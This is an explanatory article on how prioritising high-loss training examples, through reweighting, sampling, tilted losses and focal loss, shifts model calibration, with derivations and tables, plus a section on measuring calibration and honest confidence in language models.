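# How prioritising high-loss training examples changes model calibration and honesty

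## Loss, priority, calibration and honest confidence

Loss-based prioritisation is a family of machine-learning techniques that focus training on the examples a model currently gets most wrong. Engineers use it in image recognition, in systems that learn by trial and error, and in large language models. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. An accurate model can still be badly calibrated, for example if it is nearly certain of every answer but right only nine times in ten. The two are related because these techniques usually select hard examples using the model's own probabilities, and training on those examples then changes the probabilities.

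### Cross-entropy and the pull of hard examples

An image classifier gives a probability to each possible class, and a language model gives one to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, a number calculated by comparing these probabilities with the labelled answer, which is the one the dataset records as right. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which here equals minus the natural logarithm of p, the probability the model gave to the labelled answer. The loss is 0.105 at p = 0.9 and 2.303 at p = 0.1, about twenty-two times as much. An example with a loss like the second is called high-loss or hard. "Hard" means only that the current model gives the label a low probability, so both a blurred photograph and a clear photograph with the wrong label can be hard.

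For each example, training computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each of the model's parameters, then shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The model's last layer produces raw scores called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. For cross-entropy, the gradient on each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is one for the labelled answer and zero for the rest (*From Projection to Prediction*, 2025). If p is the predicted probability of the labelled answer, the gradient on that answer's logit has size 0.1 when p = 0.9 and size 0.9 when p = 0.1. It vanishes as p approaches one because, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out, the gradient contains a factor of 1 − p.

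Cross-entropy favours hard examples even without a rule that prioritises them, because each example pushes up the labelled answer's score in proportion to one minus that answer's probability. In a batch of 100 examples, suppose the labelled answer has probability 0.99 in 90 of them and 0.1 in the other 10. The pushes from the 90 easy examples sum to 0.9, while those from the 10 hard ones sum to 9, or about 91 per cent of the total. Real gradients point in many directions and partly cancel, so the sum is only a guide, but measurements support it. In *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*, Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019) trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They found that the tenth of the data with the highest loss was enough to reproduce the sign of over 80 per cent of the gradient's components. For language models,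 *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) derives a similar result, that uncertain tokens dominate fine-tuning, and *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) does so for training by reward.

Easy examples can outweigh hard ones if there are enough of them. A program that finds objects in photographs may examine a thousand patches of background for every patch that holds an object. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on each background patch and 0.1 on the object, the background patches together contribute 10, against 0.9 from the object.

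### Four forms of priority rule

A priority rule is any rule that makes some examples count more in training than others. It can act through weights, sampling, selection or the loss formula.

Weighting keeps every example and multiplies its gradient by a number. *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining* (Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2025) tests this on language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. One of its rules rescales the losses in each batch to a fixed range, then increases the weight with the loss up to the middle of that range. All examples above the midpoint get the same weight, so a few documents with unusually high loss cannot dominate the batch. The paper's convergence proof also limits the weights, since it holds only if no example gets more than twice the weight it would have under equal weighting.

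Sampling changes how often training uses an example. Selective-Backprop, a method by Jiang and colleagues, first computes each example's loss, which takes less compute than the rest of a training step. It then ranks that loss against recent ones and uses the example for an update with a probability equal to its percentile raised to a chosen power. With a power of two, an example of median loss has a 25 per cent chance of being used, and one at the 90th percentile has an 81 per cent chance. Prioritised experience replay applies the same principle to the stored experience of a system that learns by trial and error.

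Selection is blunter because the examples left out contribute nothing to that training step. In each step, *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) computed the loss on roughly 4,000 candidate regions from two photographs, discarded near-duplicates, and trained on the 128 with the highest loss.

The remaining form changes the loss itself. Focal loss, which Lin, Goyal and colleagues introduced in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017), multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class and γ is a number the engineer sets. With γ = 2, the loss shrinks a hundredfold at p = 0.9 but keeps 81 per cent of its size at p = 0.1.

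These forms overlap, since selection is weighting with weights of zero and one. In practice they differ mainly in how much they let easy examples influence training.

One reason to prioritise high-loss examples is speed. Jiang and colleagues reached a given error rate up to 3.5 times faster than with ordinary training. Another is to learn rare classes, such as the objects in Shrivastava and colleagues' and Lin and colleagues' work, which background examples far outnumbered. In language models, the concern is more often rare skills, which only a small part of the training text exercises and which the bulk of easy text can swamp. *DataFlex* (2026), a software framework for choosing and weighting training data, cites work in which emphasising hard samples improved generalisation when a model continued its training. None of these aims concerns confidence, so a rule that achieves them may improve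 calibration, worsen it or leave it unchanged.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level of confidence. Of all the answers it gives at 0.8, as Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) put it in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, 80 per cent should be correct. Overconfidence is mean confidence above accuracy, and underconfidence is mean confidence below it. The usual check is to sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the two figures in each bin. Here is an invented model that has answered 100 questions:

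| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 20 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| above 0.9 | 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | +0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here it is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.075. Overall the model is overconfident by only 0.035, with mean confidence of 0.745 against accuracy of 0.71, because underconfidence in the bottom bin offsets part of the overconfidence in the higher bins. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It also depends on where the analyst draws the bins, a weakness that Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023) note in their survey, *Calibration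 of Neural Networks*.

A worse defect of ECE is that it doesn't measure discrimination, the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. If the model attached 0.71 to every answer, its ECE would fall to zero, but its confidence would be useless for telling a good answer from a bad one. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. AUROC is 0.76 if every answer in the table carries its bin's mean confidence, and 0.5, the same as chance, if every answer gets 0.71.

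The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, and lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.171 and the constant forecast 0.206. (Some papers sum the squared error over all classes instead, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.)

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while reporting either 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.25. Cross-entropy is proper too, so with unlimited data and equal weights, a sufficiently flexible model would do best by learning the true probabilities.

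Real networks trained on cross-entropy still often end up overconfident. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by raising its confidence from 0.99 towards 0.999. Mukhoti and colleagues observed this in a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10. After the 150th pass through the data, the loss on unseen images began to rise. The rise came entirely from misclassified images, on which the network grew steadily more confident.

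A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, T, before softmax turns them into probabilities. If two possible answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a T of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. The most probable answer stays the same and only the confidence changes. The engineer fits T on data held back from training, usually by minimising cross-entropy. The fit can fail when later data differ from the held-back set.

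Specialists disagree about whether calibration or discrimination, which AUROC measures, deserves more attention. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration because it doesn't measure whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, put discrimination first. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25 per cent error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5 per cent by withholding doubtful answers, it had to withhold 52 per cent of its correct ones. The right choice depends on the use. Someone who weighs confidence against the consequences of a mistake needs accurate confidence scores, whereas someone who sends the least certain tenth of answers to a human reviewer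 needs only the correct ranking. Prioritising high-loss examples could improve one property and harm the other, so a report of either alone is weak evidence.

### Three things called a language model's confidence

For an image classifier, confidence is the probability of the chosen class, but for a language model it can mean at least three different quantities. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts earlier research by these quantities.

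Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. To measure agreement between repeated samples, researchers ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the same answer appears. Verbalised confidence is the confidence level the model writes when asked for one, such as "I am 80% sure".

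Different measures of confidence can give very different values for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held fixed the answers of five open models on four question sets and varied only the text preceding each answer when measuring its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The token score's AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the verbalised score's AUROC stayed at 0.702, so the choice of context determined which kind of confidence ranked answers better. A claim that a training method "improved the model's confidence" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of confidence was measured and in what context.

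Verbalised confidence can also be poorly calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains the stated number directly by applying a proper scoring rule to the tokens that express confidence, so that a model with a two-thirds chance of being right scores best by answering "67%".

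The names of confidence measures can be misleading. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "token probability" to mean the probabilities of the digits in the model's stated confidence, not of the tokens in its answer.

### Honest confidence

Honest confidence means that the confidence a model reports matches its own evidence about whether it is right. This includes admitting when it does not know. Calibration instead compares confidence with the facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, makes the same distinction. It counts a model as accurate when the model's belief matches the truth, and as lying when the model states something contrary to its belief with intent to mislead. "Belief" here means the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt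 pushes it towards a falsehood.

A miscalibrated model therefore need not be dishonest. Suppose a model trained on text that repeated a wrong date many times gives that date in every sample and says it is certain. Enough cases like this make the model overconfident by any measure, yet each report matches the evidence the model has. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and hold that only better knowledge can correct them. Conversely, a model that attaches 60 per cent confidence to every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but readers cannot tell from its reports which answers it would repeat every time and which it would change on the next try.

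The definition does not settle what counts as the model's own evidence. Yona and colleagues use agreement between repeated answers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the model's internal activations, and finds that they contain a well-calibrated signal of whether the answer is right. This signal is almost unrelated to the one behind the model's stated confidence. The finding suggests that much verbalised overconfidence is a failure of honest confidence, because the model has better information than it reports. It is not lying as Ren and colleagues define it, because their definition requires intent.

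*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists calibration as a component of honesty. Anthropic wants the models' uncertainty to rest on evidence, and wants them to express neither more nor less confidence than they have. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none of the reports included calibration figures.

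Anyone who trains with a priority rule, or inherits a model trained with one, has to work out from theory and whatever experiments exist whether the rule makes the model's reported confidence more or less reliable. The rule may change both the probabilities the model learns and how closely its words follow them.

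## Predicting which way a priority rule will push confidence

Training with cross-entropy fits a model's probabilities to the proportions of the examples it trains on, and a priority rule changes those proportions. The effect on confidence depends on whether the rule changes how often each answer follows a given input or only how often the input appears.

### Label-dependent and input-only priority

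Take inputs of one kind, for which answer A is right with probability η and answer B is right otherwise. Let training give weight w_A to the examples labelled A and w_B to those labelled B. (Sampling them at different rates has the same effect.) If the model gives A the probability q, its average loss on these inputs is

−η · w_A · ln q − (1 − η) · w_B · ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when

q / (1 − q) = [η / (1 − η)] × [w_A / w_B].

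The left side is the model's odds for A, the probability it gives A divided by the probability it gives B. The rule multiplies the true odds by w_A / w_B, which adds ln(w_A / w_B) to the true log-odds. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive the same identity for sampling and note that it still holds when the ratio varies between inputs.

If the two weights are equal, the shift is zero. This happens with input-only priority, which depends on the input and the model but not the label. Predictive entropy, for example, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the answers. If a model gives A a probability of 0.8, the entropy is 0.50 whether the label is A or B. The loss is 0.22 if the label is A and 1.61 if it is B, so a rule that weights by loss counts the B examples about seven times as heavily. Entropy is the average of those two losses under the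 model's own probabilities, so the two rules will often favour the same inputs. But only the loss rule, which is label-dependent, changes the probabilities the model should ideally learn.

Input-only priority is harmless in this sense only if the model is flexible enough to fit every region of the data. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the example of a straight line fitted to curved data, where the line must be wrong somewhere and the weights determine where. A small model trained mostly on uncertain inputs may therefore become less accurate and less well calibrated on the rest.

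Priority that depends on the label can push confidence in more than one direction. A rule that favours a rare class adds a constant to that class's log-odds everywhere. If a disease has a probability of 0.1 and training counts each positive case nine times, the prediction that minimises the training loss becomes 0.5. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested two types of tree-based model on five datasets and found that calibration worsened steadily as oversampling of the rare class increased. Priority by loss instead favours whichever label the model gives the lower probability, so it pulls predicted probabilities towards 0.5 from either side.

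### An answer that is right 80 per cent of the time

Suppose training samples examples in proportion to (1 − p)^γ, where p is the current model's probability for the label. Examples labelled A then have weight (1 − q)^γ and those labelled B have weight q^γ. Putting these into the formula for the odds and collecting the terms in q gives

[q / (1 − q)]^(1+γ) = η / (1 − η).

The model's log-odds settle at the true log-odds divided by 1 + γ. An answer that is right 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4. With γ = 2 the model learns the cube root of that, 1.59, and reports a probability of 0.61. (Focal loss puts the same factor inside the loss formula and has a different optimum, which Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) derive in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*.)

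This result assumes that the priorities are updated as the model trains. Fixed priorities can shift confidence much more. Fithian and Hastie compute priorities once, from a fixed pilot model, and keep each example with probability 1 − p. If the pilot is accurate, this keeps 20 per cent of the A examples and 80 per cent of the B examples, which leaves equal numbers of each, so a model trained on the sample would give each label a probability of 0.5. They oversample low-probability examples deliberately, because these are the most informative, and correct for it afterwards. With γ = 2 and no correction, only 20 per cent of the sample would be A, so the new model would give the wrong answer the higher probability.

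Tilted empirical risk minimisation, which Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021) study in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, builds priority into the objective. In place of the average loss, training minimises

(1/t) · ln(average of e^(t × loss)).

As t approaches zero, the objective becomes the ordinary average loss, and as t grows, it approaches the largest single loss. Li and colleagues show that each example's gradient is weighted in proportion to e^(t × loss). They also show that, for positive t, the objective equals the worst average loss an adversary could produce by reweighting the examples, minus a penalty for departing from equal weights. This connects the objective to distributionally robust optimisation, a family of methods that train for the worst case.

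With cross-entropy, the weight e^(t × loss) equals p^(−t), where p is the probability the model gives the label. At t = 1, a label with probability 0.1 gets nine times the weight of one with probability 0.9. At the optimum, the model learns the true probabilities raised to the power 1/(1 + t) and rescaled to sum to one, which is the same as applying a temperature of 1 + t. This follows from a result on a related family of losses in *On the alpha-loss Landscape in the Logistic Model* (Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues, 2020). At t = 1, an answer that is right 80 per cent of the time gets a probability of 0.67 if there is one alternative, but only 0.50 if the other 20 per cent is spread evenly over four. This matters for language models because they choose among many possible tokens.

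A negative t gives priority to low-loss examples. Li and colleagues use it to suppress outliers, and Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024) prove guarantees for it when the training data contain noisy outliers, in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*. But a negative t also makes predicted probabilities more extreme. At t = −0.5 it squares the odds, so a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.94. This is consistent with the scaling of log-odds that *A Tunable Loss Function for Binary Classification* (2019) derives.

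The table gives the best achievable report for three true probabilities, with two possible answers and no correction:

| Rule | True 0.60 | True 0.80 | True 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights or input-only priority | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Sampling by 1 − p, or tilt t = 1 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sampling by (1 − p)² | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Sampling by 1 − p from a fixed, accurate pilot | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
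| Tilt t = −0.5 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Except with the fixed pilot, the answers stay in the same order, so prioritising can worsen calibration without worsening discrimination. Flattening also requires labels that vary for similar inputs. If an answer is always right, its log-odds are infinite, and dividing them changes nothing.

### Undoing the shift with importance weights

Importance weighting multiplies the loss of each selected example by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose 80 of 100 examples are labelled A and 20 are labelled B, and a model gives A a probability of 0.8 on each. Selecting each example with probability 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label, yields 16 of each on average. Weights of 5 on the A examples and 1.25 on the B examples restore the totals to 80 and 20, so the probability of A that minimises the loss is again 0.8.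 The objective is then the same as in ordinary training, so any remaining benefit of the priority rule lies in faster or less noisy learning.

The correction works only if every example has some chance of being selected. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) prove this in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, a study of methods for choosing which examples to label. No weight can restore an example that a rule never selects, as happens when training keeps only the highest losses in a batch. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making selection partly random, for instance by sometimes picking an example uniformly.

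Importance weights also add noise, because an example with a 1 per cent chance of selection gets a weight of 100 when it appears. Prioritised replay often applies only part of the correction, set by an exponent. Fithian and Hastie avoid large weights by training on the flattened sample and adding the pilot model's log-odds to the result. If the model has the right form and the pilot is accurate and independent of the data, the variance of their estimate is exactly twice that of a fit to the full dataset, however small the sample. Keeping up to five times as many examples reduces the variance to 20 per cent above that of the full fit.

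Adding back a known shift can fail when the model is too simple. Fithian and Hastie describe a hypothetical disease in which eating oatmeal raises the risk for people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else. A model that ignores this difference, fitted to the whole population, estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. When the same model is fitted to equal numbers of patients and healthy people and then corrected for the sampling, the estimate is 0.44, which reverses the conclusion. The correction can also fail because of the sampling method. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* found that an analytic correction repaired the probabilities after undersampling but not after SMOTE, which generates artificial examples of the rare class and so changes the distribution of its inputs.

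### Networks that fit every training label

All of this assumes that the model has to compromise between conflicting labels, but a large network may not have to. In most datasets each input appears once, with one label, and *h-calibration* (2025) gives this as the reason good calibration on training data fails to carry over to new data. For a single example, w × (−ln p) is lowest at p = 1 for any positive weight w. A network flexible enough to treat every example separately can therefore approach certainty on all of them, including hard and mislabelled ones, and the weights affect how fast it does so.

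Byrd and Lipton tested this by training networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the other's weight and trained for 1,000 passes through the data, or epochs. Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but by the end of training this effect had largely disappeared. On average, 82 per cent of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78 per cent for models that differed only in their random starting point. The result held even when they flipped 5 per cent of the labels in each class, since the network could fit those as well.

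This happens because training with cross-entropy keeps scaling up a network's parameters even after the network classifies every training example correctly. In simple linear models, the class boundary then settles where its margin to the nearest examples is widest, so its position depends on where the examples lie, not on how heavily each is weighted in the loss. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of the effect, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced it on CIFAR-10.

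Those experiments used fixed class weights, whereas loss-based priorities change during training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extend the theory to changing weights, including schemes that repeatedly raise the weight of high-loss examples. They prove that linear models and very wide networks trained this way end up close to models trained with equal weights. Ordinary L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, prevents this only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Their main theorems require each example's weight to settle at a positive value, so they may not cover a rule that drops examples once the model has learned them or lets their share of the weight shrink to zero.

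The weights' influence fades gradually, and not in every case. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation and batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside a network, preserved some of this influence, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Removing examples had a lasting effect where weighting them did not, so results about weights may not apply to selection. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that weights also keep their influence under losses that fall more slowly than cross-entropy as the model becomes more confident in the right label.

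Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the middle ground by retraining only a network's last layer. The right weight there depends on the number of features feeding that layer divided by the number of examples. When this ratio is near zero, weighting a class by its rarity equalises the error rates of the two classes, so a class that makes up 20 per cent of the data gets a weight of 4. At a ratio of 0.2, their formula gives the same class a weight of 7. When the features outnumber the examples and the model can separate the classes, weighting no longer works.

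Training time matters just as much. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With equal weights, the network did not tell the two rare classes apart until step 183, whereas with weights favouring the rare classes it had improved evenly on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both weightings eventually lead to the same result, but few practical runs last that long. Byrd and Lipton note that engineers typically fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, for three or four epochs, while the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle.

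All these experiments measured which answers the models chose, not how confident they were. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) measured confidence in ordinary training, without a priority rule. They trained networks to distinguish cars from trucks, either on the same 10,000 images for 100 epochs or on fresh images throughout. With fresh images, ECE on unseen data stayed at or below about 0.05, even early on when the models made many mistakes. With repeated images, the models became overconfident and their ECE approached their error rate. This is the expected limit because a model that is certain of every answer but wrong 10 per cent of the time has an ECE of 0.10.

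### Two regimes

The theory therefore predicts that label-dependent priority by loss will make a model underconfident if it makes few passes over data whose outcomes vary, because it learns the flattened probabilities. If the model makes many passes and fits every label, the theory predicts overconfidence. Pretraining that covers most of the text about once is closer to the first case, and fine-tuning for many epochs on a few thousand examples is closer to the second.

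In the second case, the model becomes overconfident because it fits the training data completely, which would eventually happen with equal weights too. Prioritising high-loss examples can make it happen sooner, because a network fits hard and mislabelled examples last, and giving them more weight speeds this up. A model may also go from underconfident to overconfident during a single run. Its mean confidence will match its accuracy at some point in between, so a good calibration figure from one checkpoint is weak evidence that the method is safe.

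The underconfidence prediction assumes a flexible model, priorities based on its current probabilities, no importance weights, and test data with the same mixture of inputs and answers as the original training data. It also doesn't account for any overconfidence from ordinary training, so it should be judged against the same model trained without the rule. The overconfidence prediction assumes weak regularisation, no early stopping and some errors on new data. Neither prediction covers verbalised confidence.

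The two effects can offset each other. Farquhar and colleagues found that correcting for the choice of examples improved linear regression but could be useless or harmful in neural networks. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) reports their explanation that favouring difficult examples makes the measured loss too high, while overfitting makes it too low, so removing one error can expose the other.

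### Classifying a new rule

Someone faced with an unfamiliar rule can work out its likely effect in five steps.

1. Hold the input fixed and change the label. If the priority stays the same, it is input-only, and the ideal probabilities do not move.
2. If the priority changes, compare the weights of the possible labels. More weight on the label the model thinks unlikely flattens confidence, more weight on the likely one sharpens it, and a fixed bonus for one class raises that class's probability everywhere.
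3. Find out which model supplies the priorities and how often they are refreshed. An old model's priorities can overshoot.
4. Look for importance weights, and check that every example had a chance of selection.
5. Compare accuracy on the training labels, especially the hardest ones, with accuracy on new data. A near-perfect fit to the first and a clear gap between the two point to overconfidence, whatever the earlier steps suggest.

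*Operon-S1* (2026), a system that makes quick decisions for biomedical AI agents, samples training examples using weights based on the losses of its parent, the previous version of the model. The weight rises from 0.5 at zero loss to 1 at a loss of 5 or more, and doubles if the parent's preferred answer was wrong and had a probability at or above a set threshold. The rule uses the label and favours examples whose labels the parent gave low probability, so it should flatten confidence.

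For a yes/no question on which the parent gives 0.8 and is right 80 per cent of the time, the weights are 0.52 when the label agrees with the parent and 0.66 when it does not. The best report falls only to 0.76, provided the sample is a small part of the available data. If 0.8 reaches the threshold, the second weight doubles and the report falls to 0.61. *Operon-S1* applies temperature scaling after training, with a separate temperature for each question. This can reverse an even flattening but not the jump at the threshold, because no temperature changes the order of two answers to the same question. If the threshold were 0.8, an answer with a true probability of 0.79 would come out at 0.75, while one with a true probability of 0.80 would come out at 0.61.

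## Using focal loss

Focal loss needs no sampling scheme and no record of past losses, because the priority rule is part of the formula. If the model gives the labelled answer a probability of p, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ · ln p

and γ = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues designed it in 2017 for object detection, and they judged it by how well it found objects, not by its probabilities. In 2020 Mukhoti and colleagues recommended it for a different purpose, as a cure for overconfidence. Later work supports them for large image networks trained many times over on the same data, but not for several other cases.

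### Why focal loss slows the approach to certainty

Training follows the slope of the loss, and the factor (1 − p)^γ itself changes with p, so its value does not show directly how hard an example pulls on the model. Mukhoti and colleagues derive the pull. For the weights of a network's last layer, the focal-loss gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γ · p · (1 − p)^(γ−1) · ln p.

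With γ = 2, g is 0.029 at p = 0.9, so an easy example's gradient is about 35 times smaller than under cross-entropy, while its loss is 100 times smaller. At p = 0.1, g is 1.22, so a hard example's gradient is larger than under cross-entropy even though its loss is lower. Focal loss speeds up learning when p is below about 0.37 for γ = 1, 0.30 for γ = 2 and 0.25 for γ = 3, and slows it when p is higher.

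The slowing is almost total when the network is close to certain. At p = 0.99 with γ = 2, g is 0.0003, which nearly removes the push from 0.99 towards 0.999 that makes networks trained on cross-entropy overconfident. Mukhoti and colleagues looked for this effect in a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the weights in the last layer, where large weights produce large logits and therefore extreme probabilities. The weights were at first larger under focal loss, but between the 150th and 250th epochs they became larger under cross-entropy, just as the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated.

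Their other argument concerns entropy. For γ of at least 1, they prove that

focal loss ≥ KL(q‖p̂) − γ · H(p̂)

where q is the target distribution, p̂ is the prediction, KL is the divergence between them (zero when they match) and H(p̂) is the entropy of the prediction. Training that lowers the focal loss therefore lowers a ceiling on the right-hand side, which is small when the prediction is close to the target and also spread out. The bound explains less than it seems to, because it does not locate the minimum. For a single example with one definite label, focal loss is still lowest at p = 1, as Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge. It slows the approach to certainty without ruling it out.

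Since the pull depends on p, they also let γ depend on p. Their preferred schedule uses γ = 5 when the labelled answer has a probability below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. Each value puts the crossing point at about 0.2 to 0.25, so examples the network gets badly wrong keep a strong pull, while the pull of the rest falls quickly. If γ is 7 or more, g is already close to zero at p = 0.5, so learning stalls before the network is confident in the answer.

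### Results on images and text

Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on three photograph datasets and two text datasets, then fitted a temperature to each network on held-out data. The table gives the ECE of some of these networks before temperature scaling, in per cent, with the fitted temperature in brackets. A temperature above 1 softens the predictions of an overconfident network, and a temperature below 1 sharpens those of an underconfident network.

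| Data and network | Classes | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, ResNet-50 | 100 | 17.5 (2.1) | 12.9 (1.5) | 8.6 (1.3) | 5.1 (1.1) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, Wide-ResNet | 10 | 3.2 (2.2) | 2.7 (1.3) | 1.4 (1.1) | 1.7 (0.9) |
| Tiny-ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 | 200 | 15.3 (1.4) | 7.6 (1.2) | 3.0 (1.0) | 1.9 (1.0) |
| 20 Newsgroups articles, convolutional network | 20 | 17.9 (3.4) | 15.1 (2.6) | 12.1 (1.6) | 8.7 (1.5) |
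| SST film-review sentences, Tree-LSTM | 2 | 7.4 (1.8) | 6.8 (1.6) | 3.1 (1.0) | 16.1 (0.5) |

Replacing cross-entropy with the variable schedule lowered the ECE of the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 from 17.5 to 4.5 per cent, while the error rate stayed at about 23 per cent. But temperature scaling alone lowered the cross-entropy network's ECE to 3.4 per cent. With scaling applied to both, the focal-loss network's ECE was 2.0 per cent. The schedule had the lower ECE after scaling in all eleven combinations of data and network, though by less than half a percentage point in six of them. Much of the improvement can therefore be obtained by fitting a single number, the temperature, without changing the training.

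Stopping cross-entropy training early is a poorer substitute for focal loss. When Mukhoti and colleagues kept the version with the lowest ECE on held-out data, calibration improved, but the network made considerably more mistakes.

ECE also flatters focal loss on text. Cross-entropy measured on test data is a proper score, and after scaling the schedule improved it for all nine image combinations but worsened it on both text datasets, from 0.88 to 0.94 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.41 to 0.50 on SST. (They chose each temperature to minimise ECE, so neither loss was necessarily at its best on this score.)

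The SST result is the clearest case of too much focal loss. At γ = 2 the model needed no rescaling. At γ = 3 its ECE was more than double that of cross-entropy, and the fitted temperature of 0.5 shows that it was underconfident. The variable schedule, in which γ is never below 3, also did worse than cross-entropy, with an ECE of 9.2 per cent. Sharpening the predictions removed most of the miscalibration. After scaling, the γ = 3 model had an ECE of 1.8 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for cross-entropy.

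### Why a true 0.8 becomes 0.63

Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that focal loss is not a proper scoring rule for any γ above zero. Even with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the probabilities that minimise it differ from the true ones. The possible answers to each question stay in the correct order, so the model can always choose the best one.

They also give an exact conversion from the probabilities that minimise focal loss to the true ones: divide each reported probability by its own value of g, then rescale the results to sum to one. Suppose a model trained with γ = 2 gives two possible answers 0.63 and 0.37. The values of g are 0.352 and 0.860, the divisions give 1.79 and 0.43, and rescaling gives 0.81 and 0.19. Solving the same formula in the other direction shows what a perfectly trained model would report for a given truth:

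| γ | True 0.60 | True 0.80 | True 0.95 | True 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Focal loss flattens predictions slightly less than sampling examples in proportion to (1 − p)^γ, which divides the log-odds by 1 + γ. With two possible answers, focal loss divides them by about 1.8, 2.7 and 3.6 for γ = 1, 2 and 3. This divisor barely changes along each row of the table, so rescaling with a single temperature would almost undo the flattening.

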